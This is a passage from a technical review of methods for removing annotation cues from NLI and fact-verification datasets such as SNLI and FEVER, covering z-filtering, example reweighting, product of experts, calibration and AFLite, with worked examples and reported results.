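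Besides single words, Wu and colleagues' features include bigrams, the length of the hypothesis, its word overlap with the premise, and the prediction of a BERT model that sees only the hypothesis. That prediction had a $z$ above 420 for each label in SNLI, compared with 93 for "sleeping", the strongest single word for contradiction. The next section covers methods that use such predictions to set weights. Another feature is present in every example, so the filter also keeps the labels balanced.

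The BERT-base results show the effect of filtering alone and of filtering followed by replacing the removed examples with generated ones. SNLI-hard contains the test examples that a hypothesis-only model got wrong.

| Training data | Examples | SNLI (%) | SNLI-hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI | 549,000 | 90.45 | 80.34 |
| SNLI after z-filtering | 127,000 | 84.93 | 80.52 |
| SNLI plus generated examples, no z-filtering | 1,142,000 | 90.67 | 80.85 |
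| SNLI plus generated examples, both z-filtered | 549,000 | 88.15 | 82.20 |

Filtering alone removed more than three quarters of SNLI and lowered the score on the ordinary test by 5.5 points. The score on SNLI-hard rose by 0.2 points, which is well within the variation between seeds. The gap between the two tests narrowed from ten points to about four, almost entirely because the score on the ordinary test fell.

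In the last row, with the training set back at its original size, accuracy on SNLI-hard was 1.9 points higher than with the original data. Adding generated examples without the filter gained only 0.5 points, even with twice as many examples in total. The filter therefore probably helps, but the loss of data hides the benefit when the removed examples aren't replaced.

Wu and colleagues' best SNLI mixture reached 82.8% on SNLI-hard. A similar mixture for MNLI raised the score on HANS, the test of misleading word overlap, from 54.4% to 67.7%. Both gains also depend on a generator they had trained to avoid the cues.

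Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *FinNLI*, applied z-filtering to a dataset that pairs sentences from financial documents with hypotheses written by two language models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. Llama often hedged when asked for a neutral hypothesis. Before filtering, "may" had a $z$ of 94.7 for the neutral label and "might" had 56.8. After filtering, "might" fell to 25.8 and "may" dropped out of the top ten.

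The ten strongest remaining features all still had a $z$ above 25, about five times the threshold Gardner and colleagues used for SNLI. The highest, at 35.2, was the link between high word overlap and entailment. The scores stayed high partly because the filter blocks only the 20 worst features per label at any moment, and many others can rise to nearly the same level. Magomere and colleagues found that a longer list or smaller batches lowered the scores further but removed more examples.

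A fall in $z$ can also overstate the improvement. Since $z$ grows with the square root of the number of occurrences, deleting examples at random lowers it too. Keeping a random fifth of the data would have reduced $z$ for "might" by about as much as the filter did. Reporting $\hat p$ alongside $z$ would distinguish a weaker association from a smaller sample.

A model trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 83% to 85% on the three kinds of financial text before filtering and 79% to 82% afterward. Magomere and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the filter removed examples the model had solved through familiar biases, but the removed examples could also just have been easier. The comparison does not show whether training on the filtered data makes a model more robust, because the model had not trained on that data.

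### Balanced words can leave biased phrases

Balancing individual words across labels can leave combinations of words unbalanced. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, illustrate this with a sentiment dataset of four examples: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the word pairs, but it would then label "not very good" as positive because the phrase contains "very good", and it could only guess the label of "good" by itself.

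Serrano and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They reweighted SNLI, QNLI (questions paired with sentences that may answer them) and QQP (pairs of possibly duplicate questions) to balance every word that occurred at least 100 times (3,866 words in SNLI). In SNLI, the average gap between a word's label shares and equal shares fell from 0.057 to 0.040, but the average gap for a random sample of 200 bigrams rose from 0.059 to 0.122. QNLI and QQP showed the same pattern. In MNLI, whose words were already fairly balanced, reweighting made even single words less balanced.

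They then tested whether models trained on the reweighted data were still biased. For the 50 words most strongly tied to each label, they split the test examples containing those words into ones with the usual label and ones with an unusual label. A model that has not learned the bias should make errors at the same rate in both groups. A permutation test gives the probability that, if the errors were spread at random, the usual-label group would have an advantage at least as large as the one observed.

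For RoBERTa-large trained on SNLI, that probability was at most $2.2\times10^{-23}$ before reweighting and at most $3.2\times10^{-14}$ after, across three seeds. The evidence of bias weakened but was still overwhelming. It also remained strong on QQP, while the weak evidence on QNLI disappeared. Pretraining cannot explain all of the remaining bias, because small networks trained from scratch showed strong evidence of bias on all three reweighted datasets.

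These probabilities measure how certain the bias is, and a large test set can make even a small bias certain. They are still hard to reconcile with the idea that balanced words produce an unbiased model. Serrano and colleagues suggest two possible causes besides the bigrams. The unusual examples may be too few and too similar to learn from, whatever their weight, and some may be of poor quality.

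The bigram problem affects Schuster and colleagues' method less because it balances n-grams as well as single words. The method can still miss longer or interrupted patterns.

### Which correlations should go

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, disputes the assumption that every correlation between a word and a label is spurious. The paper replies to Gardner and colleagues with a small model of restaurant reviews such as "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts a positive label, although replacing it with "sushi" would not change the sentiment of the sentence. "Amazing" and "wasn't" can also predict the label, but changing either word can reverse the label.

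Eisenstein would concentrate on the first kind, words that predict the label even though changing them does not change the label. The other words are unlikely to be balanced. Unless exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation, either the negations or the adjectives will predict sentiment. Such correlations can arise without any annotator bias, so someone who knows the task has to decide which ones are harmful, because word counts alone cannot show this.

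"Did not" belongs with "wasn't", since removing it from "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" reverses the label. A verifier that ignored it would be useless. In fact verification, changing a name or a date can reverse the label just as easily, so few words in a claim are as irrelevant to the label as "pizza". The reason to balance them is that, in this task, a cue in the claim should never be enough to determine the label without the evidence.

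*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) makes this distinction precise with two probabilities. A feature's probability of necessity for a label is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce that label. Negation often has high necessity and low sufficiency for contradiction, while an irrelevant feature is low on both.

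They tested what balancing does to each type by training RoBERTa-large on subsets of MNLI in which all labels were equally common. Their irrelevant feature was two exclamation marks added to the end of a hypothesis. Models trained only on examples with the marks did about as well on examples without them, and vice versa. Their necessary feature was high word overlap between premise and hypothesis. Models trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially those labelled entailment, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training. Recognising entailment takes different skills in the two groups, such as knowing synonyms in one and facts about the world in the other.

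This suggests that for "did not", the variety of conflicting claims matters at least as much as their total weight. It also complicates Serrano and colleagues' test, because if examples with an unusual label are harder for reasons such as double negation, a model can do worse on them without following the cue.

Schwartz and Stanovsky further object that complete balancing would destroy what a model needs to learn. Their example is the XOR function, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Neither input alone predicts the output, but the pair determines it. Balancing the pairs too would mean including each pair once with output 0 and once with output 1, which would leave nothing to learn. They also argue that models need default assumptions, such as who is president, when the context omits that information.

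Both arguments are weaker against balancing claim cues. A verifier should follow the evidence rather than its default answer to the claim, though it still needs general knowledge to understand the evidence. A dataset can also balance everything in the claim without changing the relation between claim and evidence, as FEVER Symmetric does.

Filtering or reweighting FEVER's training set cannot stop the full text of a claim from perfectly predicting its label, because the dataset gives each claim only one label. Balancing the labels for each claim would require new examples that pair the same claim with different evidence.

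## Down-weighting examples that a claim-only model can solve

Counting phrases finds only the cues that someone decided to count. A claim-only model can pick up other patterns in the wording that predict the label, so researchers also use such a model to find shortcut examples:

1. Train a claim-only model on the training claims and their labels.
2. For each training example, record the probability $q_y$ that this model gives to the correct label $y$.
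3. Train the main model on claims and evidence, reducing the influence of examples with a high $q_y$.

At test time the main model works alone.

The claim-only model can be very simple. In *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) represent a claim by the largest value of each word-embedding dimension across its words, then feed the result to a small neural classifier. This representation keeps rough information about which words the claim contains but discards their order. The classifier's accuracy on FEVER is 60.6%.

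A stronger claim-only model finds more cues in the wording of claims, but it may also use factual knowledge to predict labels. BERT might give a high $q_y$ to a refuted claim because facts learned in pretraining contradict it. The method would then down-weight the example even though its wording contains no cue.

### Scoring claims the model has not seen

A claim-only model should not score the claims it trained on. FEVER gives each claim only one label, so a large enough model can memorise every label, and $q_y$ then approaches 1 for both shortcut and conflicting examples. Suppose that a supported claim containing "did not" should get a $q_y$ of 0.1. If the model has memorised the claim and gives it 0.99 instead, a weight of $1-q_y$ falls from 0.9 to 0.01, and an example that should be emphasised has almost no effect on training.

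Held-out folds prevent a claim-only model from scoring examples it was trained on. With five folds, for example, each of five models trains on four folds and scores the remaining one. For FEVER, claims written from the same Wikipedia page should stay in the same fold, because a model that has trained on one variation of a claim may recognise another.

Published methods follow this advice only loosely. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, train a weak model on a small random sample, using the whole input rather than only the claim, and score only the examples outside that sample. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train the claim-only model alongside the main model on the same examples. A small classifier can memorise less, which limits the damage but does not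 rule it out.

### Removal and fixed weights

The bluntest way to use the scores is to remove every example whose $q_y$ exceeds a threshold, but this can create a new shortcut. Take again the 100 FEVER claims containing "did not", of which 83 are labeled Refuted and 11 and 6 have the other two labels. Suppose the claim-only model has learned exactly these shares and nothing else about the claims. A threshold of 0.8 removes all 83 refuted claims and keeps the other 17, so "did not" now rules out Refuted, and the main model can learn this as easily as the old shortcut.

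Something similar happens in real data. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues counted six words, including "not" and "never", in FEVER's training claims. At least one of them appears in 16.4% of refuted claims and 1.2% of the others. Among the 76,368 examples that their bag-of-words model never learned or later forgot, at least one appears in 1.6% of refuted claims and 3.1% of the others, so the cue for Refuted became a weak cue against it. This is the effect to expect from removing easy examples, although their model sees the evidence as well as the claim.

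Example reweighting keeps every example and gives it a weight of $1-q_y$. If $p_y$ is the main model's probability for the correct label, the loss is

$$L=-(1-q_y)\log p_y.$$

In the "did not" example, the refuted claims now have a total weight of $83\times0.17\approx14.1$ and the others have $11\times0.89+6\times0.94\approx15.4$, so the refuted share falls from 83% to 48%. With only two labels, the weights would balance exactly, however strong the cue. If a share $s$ of the claims with the cue has one label, and the claim-only model gives that label probability $s$, each label's total weight is proportional to $s(1-s)$.

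Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raise the same factor to a power $\gamma$ and call the result debiased focal loss:

$$L=-(1-q_y)^{\gamma}\log p_y.$$

Setting $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary training and $\gamma=1$ gives example reweighting. They use $\gamma=2$, which overcorrects if the claim-only probabilities are accurate. With two labels, the ratio of the two total weights is

$$\frac{s(1-s)^{\gamma}}{(1-s)s^{\gamma}}=\left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{\gamma-1}.$$

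At $\gamma=2$ this is $(1-s)/s$, the inverse of the original ratio, so a phrase that appeared with Refuted 83% of the time would appear with it 17% of the time after weighting.

Examples can also be weighted by $1/q_y$, which Xiong and colleagues call Inverse-Reweight. This gives every label the same total weight, however many labels there are, but a few examples get most of the weight. In the "did not" example, each claim with the rarest label counts about 17 times as much as it would in ordinary training.

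| Treatment of the 100 claims | Refuted's share of the weight (%) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83 | 100 |
| Removal above 0.8 | 0 | 17 |
| Weight $1-q_y$ | 48 | 53 |
| Weight $(1-q_y)^2$ | 15 | 23 |
| Weight $1/q_y$ | 33 | 33 |

Filtering can avoid reversing the cue by keeping each example at random with probability $1-q_y$, which would on average reach the same balance as weighting by $1-q_y$. But it would leave only about 30 of the 100 claims, while the weights give an effective sample size of 53.

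### Product of experts

Product of experts changes the prediction that the loss judges, instead of multiplying the loss by a weight. It multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label $k$ and rescales them to add up to one:

$$r_k=\frac{q_k\,p_k}{\sum_j q_j\,p_j},\qquad L=-\log r_y.$$

Training adjusts the main model so that the combined prediction is correct. If the claim-only model gives a high probability to the correct label, the main model needs to contribute little. If the claim-only model gives a high probability to a wrong label, the main model has to outweigh it. If the claim-only model gives every label the same probability, $r_k=p_k$ and training proceeds as usual.

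Product of experts differs from reweighting in its gradient. Each step of ordinary training raises the main model's logit for the correct label (its score before conversion to a probability) in proportion to $1-p_y$. Example reweighting and debiased focal loss multiply this increase by a constant for each example. Product of experts replaces $1-p_y$ with $1-r_y$, which depends on both the main model and the claim-only model.

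Suppose there are two labels, the claim-only model gives Refuted a probability of 0.9, and the main model gives the correct label 0.6. If the correct label is Refuted, the combined probability is

$$r_y=\frac{0.9\times0.6}{0.9\times0.6+0.1\times0.4}\approx0.93,$$

which leaves a push of 0.07. If the correct label is Supported,

$$r_y=\frac{0.1\times0.6}{0.1\times0.6+0.9\times0.4}\approx0.14,$$

and the push is 0.86. Ordinary training would give 0.40 in both cases. Example reweighting would give 0.04 and 0.36, so it never pushes harder than ordinary training does.

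Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, analyse the two-label case in terms of log-odds. If $m$ and $w$ are the log-odds that the main model and the frozen weaker model give the correct label, the push is

$$1-r_y=\frac{1}{1+e^{m+w}}.$$

The weaker model therefore changes how confident the main model must be before an example stops affecting its training. If the claim-only model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.9, then $w=-2.2$. When the main model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, $m=2.2$ and the two terms cancel. The push is still 0.5, as large as for an undecided model in ordinary training. The main model has to give the correct label a probability of almost 0.99 to bring the combined probability up to 0.9.

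Down-weighting works only if the training set has enough examples in which the shortcut predicts the wrong label. Sanh and colleagues inserted an artificial cue into MNLI and found that product of experts also lost accuracy as the cue came close to always matching the label, because very few counterexamples remained.

The theoretical case for multiplying the probabilities rests on a further assumption. Let $c$ be the cue and $s$ the information that the verifier should use. If $c$ and $s$ are independent once the label is known, then

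$$P(y\mid c,s)\propto\frac{P(y\mid c)\,P(y\mid s)}{P(y)}.$$

If the claim-only model has learned $P(y\mid c)$, the main model can make the combined prediction correct by learning the rest of the expression, which no longer contains the cue.

FEVER probably violates this assumption. Evidence that refutes a claim containing "did not" often states that the event happened, while evidence that refutes a claim without a negation often gives a different name or date. So even among refuted claims, the cue is correlated with what the evidence contains. The method may still help, but it isn't guaranteed to remove exactly the cue's contribution.

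### Confidence regularization

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, wanted the main model to keep learning from shortcut examples without becoming too sure of them. Their method, confidence regularization, changes the target instead of the weight. They first train a teacher, a copy of the main model, on the whole dataset in the ordinary way. They then flatten the teacher's probabilities $t_k$ according to how well the claim-only model does:

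$$S_k=\frac{t_k^{\,1-q_y}}{\sum_j t_j^{\,1-q_y}},\qquad L=-\sum_k S_k\log p_k.$$

The target is close to the teacher's prediction when $q_y$ is near zero, and it approaches equal probabilities for all labels as $q_y$ approaches 1. The gradient for label $k$ is $p_k-S_k$, so training lowers the main model's probability $p_k$ when it is above the target $S_k$ and raises it when it is below.

In the worked example, suppose the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.95. If that label is Refuted, flattening lowers the target to about 0.57. The main model already gives the label 0.60, so training pushes its logit slightly down. If the label is Supported, the target falls only to 0.93, and training pushes the logit up.

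| Method | Push on the correct logit if Refuted | Push on the correct logit if Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Removal above 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Example reweighting | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Debiased focal loss, $\gamma=2$ | 0.004 | 0.32 |
| Product of experts | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Confidence regularization | −0.03 | 0.33 |

The formula for $S_k$ has a weakness on conflicting examples. The target comes from the teacher rather than the dataset's label, and a low $q_y$ leaves that target almost unchanged. If the teacher has followed the cue to the wrong answer, the main model learns that answer too. This is probably uncommon, because the teacher is predicting examples it trained on. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that BERT failed to learn, or learned and later forgot, only 21,066 of the 242,911 FEVER training examples they used, but those may well include many of the conflicting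 ones.

### Results on FEVER

The main FEVER comparisons date from 2019 to 2021 and use BERT-base, so they are useful for comparing the methods but not for judging current verifiers. The FEVER Symmetric scores below are for the 717 newly written pairs. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues do not name the version they used, but their baseline matches this one.

| Source | Training method | FEVER (%) | FEVER Symmetric (%) |
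|---|---|---|---|
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Ordinary | 85.99 | 56.49 |
| | Debiased focal loss | 83.07 | 64.02 |
| | Product of experts | 86.46 | 66.25 |
| Utama and colleagues | Ordinary | 85.8 | 57.9 |
| | Bigram reweighting | 85.5 | 61.7 |
| | Product of experts | 83.3 | 61.7 |
| | Confidence regularization | 86.4 | 60.5 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Ordinary | 87.1 | 56.5 |
| | Inverse-Reweight | 84.3 | 60.8 |
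| | Product of experts | 84.0 | 62.0 |

Every method raised the score on FEVER Symmetric. None of the three papers tests the plain $1-q_y$ weights with a claim-only model on FEVER. The closest method is debiased focal loss, which raised the score by 7.5 points on FEVER Symmetric and lowered it by 2.9 on FEVER. Such a drop would be expected if squaring the weights reversed some cues, but the table alone is not enough to confirm this.

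Utama and colleagues' comparison includes the bigram reweighting of Schuster and colleagues, which uses phrase counts instead of a claim-only model. It equalled product of experts on the 717 pairs and lost 0.3 points on FEVER, while product of experts lost 2.5. On the newer version of FEVER Symmetric, which has 712 pairs, it gained 2.1 points and product of experts gained 1.1. On this evidence, a claim-only model, which can find any cue in the claim, did no better than a list of phrases.

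Confidence regularization gained 2.6 points on the 717 pairs, less than bigram reweighting or product of experts, but it was the only method in that comparison that also improved on FEVER. Part of its benefit may be unrelated to cues, since training a model on the predictions of an identical teacher often helps by itself. On HANS, the NLI test of misleading word overlap, Utama and colleagues found that such training without flattening raised accuracy from 61.1% to 64.4%, while the full method reached 69.1%. They did not repeat this comparison on FEVER.

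### Why the gains differ

Product of experts improved performance on FEVER Symmetric by 9.8 points in Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' experiment, 3.8 in Utama and colleagues' and 5.5 in Xiong and colleagues'. The three baselines are within 1.4 points of each other, so they explain little of the variation in these gains.

Random seeds probably don't explain the difference either. Utama and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.5 points over five runs of product of experts, and Xiong and colleagues report 1.3. The score of 66.25% is about three standard deviations above both of their averages, though five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

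The claim-only models are a more likely cause. Utama et al. and Xiong et al. first train a simple word-embedding model and then freeze it. Karimi Mahabadi et al. add a claim-only branch to the main model and train the two together, but the branch's own loss does not change any layers they share. The branch has learned little at the start, so training begins almost as usual and the correction grows as the branch learns. The two designs will give different probabilities for the same claims, which matters because product of experts uses the probabilities themselves, not just the top label.

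The training set's uneven labels also complicate this method, as they did reweighting by phrases. When a claim contains no cue, a claim-only model should predict roughly the overall label shares, which are 55% Supported, 20% Refuted and 25% NEI. Weights of $1-q_y$ would then change the mix to about 42%, 27% and 32% even if the dataset contained no cues. Product of experts goes further, because dividing by $P(y)$ in the formula above removes the label frequencies altogether.

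Both test sets have balanced labels, so this correction alone could raise scores on either one. None of the three papers reports a control run that balances only the labels.

### When the claim-only probabilities are wrong

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 90% of the labels to which it gives 0.9 are correct. For most uses of a classifier, poor calibration does no harm as long as the correct label gets the highest probability. Calibration matters more in product of experts because the main model learns to compensate for whatever probabilities the claim-only model predicts.

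In the earlier two-label case, 83% of the claims containing "did not" are labelled Refuted, so the true odds of Refuted are $0.83/0.17\approx4.9$. If the claim-only model gives 0.83, its odds are the same and the main model has nothing to learn from the phrase. If it gives 0.95, its odds are 19. The main model then has to supply odds of $4.9/19\approx0.26$ to make the combined prediction right, or a probability of about 0.20 for Refuted, so it learns to treat "did not" as a sign of Supported.

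If the claim-only model is underconfident, the main model still learns part of the cue. When the claim-only model assigns Refuted a probability of 0.65, for example, the main model compensates by learning a probability of about 0.72 for Refuted.

An overconfident claim-only model can also cause errors on ordinary FEVER claims. Suppose the claim and evidence together justify a probability of 0.9 for Refuted, or odds of 9, while the claim-only model gives 0.95, or odds of 19. The main model's odds for Refuted become $9/19\approx0.47$, so it answers Supported. Xiong and colleagues prove that, with two balanced labels, an ideally trained main model fails to give the best in-distribution answer exactly when the claim-only probability for that answer is higher than its probability given all the information.

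They also prove, under the same independence assumption, that once the calibration error passes a threshold, the main model agrees less often with the answer the evidence supports as the error grows. The threshold is lower for tasks in which even the full evidence leaves doubt about the label. A small calibration error may therefore be harmless when the evidence is decisive.

To measure calibration, Xiong and colleagues group a model's predictions by probability and compare each group's average with how often the label actually occurs. Their FEVER claim-only model had an average gap of 7.11 percentage points. They tried two corrections:

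- Temperature scaling divides all the model's logits by one number, chosen to fit the labels. It makes every prediction more or less confident but never changes which label comes first.
- Dirichlet calibration multiplies the logarithms of the probabilities by a fitted matrix, so it can correct each label differently. Xiong and colleagues fitted it with five-fold cross-validation and averaged the results.

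| Claim-only model used in product of experts | Calibration error (points) | FEVER (%) | FEVER Symmetric, 717 pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 7.11 | 84.0 | 62.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.23 | 82.0 | 63.3 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 1.73 | 87.1 | 65.9 |

Dirichlet calibration added 3.9 points on FEVER Symmetric and recovered the whole loss on FEVER. It also raised Inverse-Reweight from 60.8% to 63.8% on FEVER Symmetric and from 84.3% to 87.0% on FEVER. With calibrated probabilities, product of experts comes within half a point of the 66.25% reported by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, so the quality of the claim-only probabilities could explain most of the difference between the papers. Testing this would require measuring the calibration of their claim-only branch.

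Better calibration may not explain all of the improvement. The Dirichlet correction also raised the claim-only model's accuracy from 60.6% to 62.7%, so that model became better at detecting cues as well as better calibrated. Temperature scaling is a cleaner test because it leaves accuracy unchanged, but it barely reduced the calibration error. With it, the main model gained 1.3 points on FEVER Symmetric but lost two points on FEVER, as would be expected if temperature scaling mainly made the claim-only model more confident. Xiong and colleagues attribute some of the high FEVER scores after Dirichlet calibration to the different mix of labels in the development set.

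Calibration helped less where the probabilities were already good. For a hypothesis-only model on MNLI, Dirichlet calibration reduced the calibration error from 3.01 to 0.87 points. The debiased model's accuracy on examples that a hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong stayed at 79.4%, and its ordinary MNLI accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.7%. The hypothesis-only model had been underconfident, so calibrating it strengthened the debiasing and increased the loss of ordinary accuracy that came with it.

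In their work on unknown biases, Utama and colleagues deliberately chose an overconfident weak model. It was right only 60% to 70% of the time but gave more than 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9. Most weights of $1-q_y$ are then close to zero or one, so reweighting is almost the same as removing examples. When Xiong and colleagues calibrated a similar weak model on MNLI, product of experts improved on both MNLI and HANS, which favours accurate probabilities over extreme ones.

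Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification*, argue that unreliable claim-only scores can lead to down-weighting examples that contain no bias. They leave the weights of the training examples unchanged and subtract the claim-only model's output from the fact-verification model's output at test time. Bad scores therefore don't affect the training examples, but the final verdict still depends on the claim-only model.

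### Removal compared with reweighting

None of these papers trains a model on FEVER with the high-scoring examples removed, so they don't show whether removing those examples works better or worse than down-weighting them. The closest experiment is by Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, who report poor performance from training only on forgettable examples, which make up 31% of the FEVER training set when the bag-of-words model selects them. However, they do not select the examples with a claim-only model or test weights based on the same scores.

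A direct comparison would use one set of held-out, calibrated scores to train the same verifier in three ways: removing examples above a threshold, keeping examples at random with probability $1-q_y$, and weighting all examples by $1-q_y$. It would also need matched random subsets as controls. The "did not" example suggests that the weights would do best and the threshold worst, because a threshold can reverse a cue and leaves the fewest claims to learn from. Real scores vary even among claims with the same phrase, so a threshold might do less harm in practice.

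## Removing predictable examples without naming the cue

A claim-only model finds cues only in the claim, but AFLite, an algorithm for filtering datasets, doesn't require anyone to know where the cue is. It removes examples whose labels a simple classifier can predict from a neural network's representation of the input. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to build a dataset of pronoun puzzles. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) then analysed it and applied it to NLI and images. Neither paper tests it on fact verification.

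### How AFLite works

1. Fine-tune a "warm-up" model on a small random sample of the data, then set that sample aside. Le Bras and colleagues used 10% of SNLI.
2. Use the warm-up model to turn every other example into an embedding, a list of numbers from the layer just before the output. The embeddings stay fixed from here on.
3. Split the examples at random into a training part and a held-out part. Train a linear classifier on the embeddings in the training part and let it predict the labels of the rest. Repeat this with new random splits (64 of them for SNLI).
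4. Give each example a predictability score, the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
5. Remove the $k$ examples with the highest scores, but none with a score below a threshold $\tau$.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on the remaining examples. Stop when fewer than $k$ examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

For one version of SNLI, Le Bras and colleagues set $k=10{,}000$ and $\tau=0.75$. Each classifier scores only examples it did not train on, as with the held-out folds for a claim-only model.

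If $p_i$ is the predictability score of example $i$ in a dataset $S$, the average score

$$R(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}p_i$$

estimates how accurately a linear classifier can predict unseen labels from the embeddings. Le Bras and colleagues call this the representation bias. The ideal filter would find the subset of a given size with the lowest $R$, but there are far too many subsets to check. AFLite instead removes the largest terms, recalculates the scores and continues.

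### A small example with two kinds of embedding

Suppose that ten of 20 claims contain "did not", and that eight of these are Refuted and two Supported. The other ten contain no negation, and five are Refuted and five Supported. Suppose also that the embeddings encode only whether a claim contains "did not". To keep the arithmetic simple, each classifier trains on all the claims but one, and gives the held-out claim the most common label among the other claims in its group.

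Holding out a refuted claim with "did not" leaves seven refuted and two supported claims in its group, so the classifier correctly answers Refuted and the claim scores 1. The two supported claims in that group score 0. All ten claims without negation also score 0, because holding one out leaves its label outnumbered five to four.

With $k=2$, the filter removes two of the refuted claims in each round and scores the rest again. The number of refuted claims with "did not" falls from eight to six, four and then two. When two are left, holding out any claim in the group leaves its label outnumbered two to one. All scores are then 0, and the filter stops. It has kept 14 claims, and "did not" no longer predicts the label.

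With $k=8$, the filter removes all eight refuted claims at once. "Did not" then appears only in supported claims, so the two remaining claims score 1 and the filter deletes them in the next round. The main model would train on no claims containing "did not". Small slices and repeated scoring therefore avoid the reversed cue that a single threshold can create.

Now suppose the embeddings encode the claim and the evidence together. Suppose also that, for the ten claims without negation, the evidence repeats the claim's name or date if the label is Supported and gives a different one if it is Refuted. If the warm-up model has learned to detect this match, the linear classifier gets these ten claims right too. No conflicting examples balance out this pattern, so the scores stay high while the filter removes one claim after another. The filter therefore deletes the examples that could teach a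 verifier to compare a claim with its evidence.

In practice, the minimum size limits this damage, and a warm-up model trained on little data learns only the easier comparisons. For example, AFLite removed an SNLI example that pairs the hypothesis "A man smiles" with a premise about a man smiling behind a food stand. The label is entailment, which a model can properly infer by reading both sentences.

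AFLite accepts any representation, so it could use claim-only embeddings for fact verification without a change to the algorithm. However, the filter would then miss cues in the relation between claim and evidence, such as the number of words they share.

Cues can lie in the relation between words, where no word list would find them. In one of the WinoGrande puzzles that AFLite removed, a monkey loved playing with the balls but ignored the blocks "because he found them exciting". A model can get the answer by matching the positive word "exciting" with the thing the monkey loved. Sakaguchi and colleagues compared AFLite with a filter based on word-label associations. They used the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far apart examples with different answers lay along the main direction of the embeddings. The divergence was 2.53 before filtering,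 2.42 after the word filter and 0.12 after AFLite. The comparison favours AFLite because it filtered on those same embeddings.

Workers had written the puzzles in pairs that differ by a word or two and have opposite answers. AFLite scores each puzzle separately, and for about a third of the puzzles it kept, it had removed the other half of the pair. On a fact-verification dataset that pairs the same claim with contrasting evidence, the same kind of filter could remove one member of a pair and make the claim alone a cue to the label again.

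### AFLite on SNLI

Le Bras and colleagues trained one RoBERTa-large model on all of SNLI, one on the third that AFLite kept, and one on a random third. They then tested all three on other NLI datasets without further training. The HANS rows cover only pairs in which the premise does not entail the hypothesis, even though the hypothesis reuses the premise's words or copies a continuous stretch or a complete phrase or clause of it.

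| Test | All 550,000 (%) | Random 182,000 (%) | AFLite 182,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, reused words | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS, continuous stretch | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS, complete phrase | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| World knowledge | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| Stress test, competence | 77.9 | 68.4 | 79.1 |
| Stress test, noise | 79.8 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

On HANS, the model trained on the filtered third scores 6 to 18 points higher than the model trained on the full dataset, and its lead over the model trained on a random third is much larger. The result for complete phrases is the least certain, because the filtered model's score had a standard deviation of 15 points over five seeds.

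A change in the label mix may explain part of the gain. Le Bras and colleagues note that the filtered data contains many more neutral examples than contradictions, while a random subset keeps SNLI's roughly equal proportions. Any model that answers "entailment" less often will do better on pairs where that answer is always wrong. Testing models on the HANS pairs where "entailment" is correct, or giving the random subset the same label mix as the filtered data, would show how much of the gain comes from this change.

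Outside HANS, filtering made little difference. Accuracy rose by about a point on logic, word meaning and the competence test. It fell by 2.7 points on sentences that test who did what to whom, by 1.5 on sentences with distracting additions and by 0.3 on sentences with typing errors. On world knowledge, the model trained on the random third of the data did best.

The gains on Adversarial NLI, a test built in three rounds of increasing difficulty, were 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points. The models received extra training on each round's data, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained on a random subset. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually hard photographs, an image classifier scored 20.6% after training on all the data. It scored 10.4% after training on the 40% that AFLite selected and 8.5% after training on a random 40%, so AFLite's selection helped but made up little of the loss from training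 on less data.

AFLite's best-known result is a fall in accuracy on SNLI from 92.6% to 62.6%. That result used a stricter filter, which kept 92,000 training examples, and the lower score was measured on a development set filtered in the same way. Most of the fall is therefore due to the harder test. RoBERTa trained on a random 92,000 examples still scored 88.3% on the ordinary development set.

| Accuracy on SNLI's development set | Unfiltered (%) | Filtered (%) |
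|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 48.5 |
| Humans | 88.1 | 77.8 |

The hypothesis-only score shows that AFLite removed many cues in the hypothesis without being told what they were. On QNLI, where the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question, filtering lowered the score of a model that saw only the sentence from 63.9% to just 59.4%. A filter that targets predictability in general may remove little of one particular kind.

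The human score fell by ten points, so AFLite also removed examples that were simply easy, or raised the share of doubtful labels. One example it kept labels the pair "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" and "A man giving a speech" as neutral, though many readers would call it entailment.

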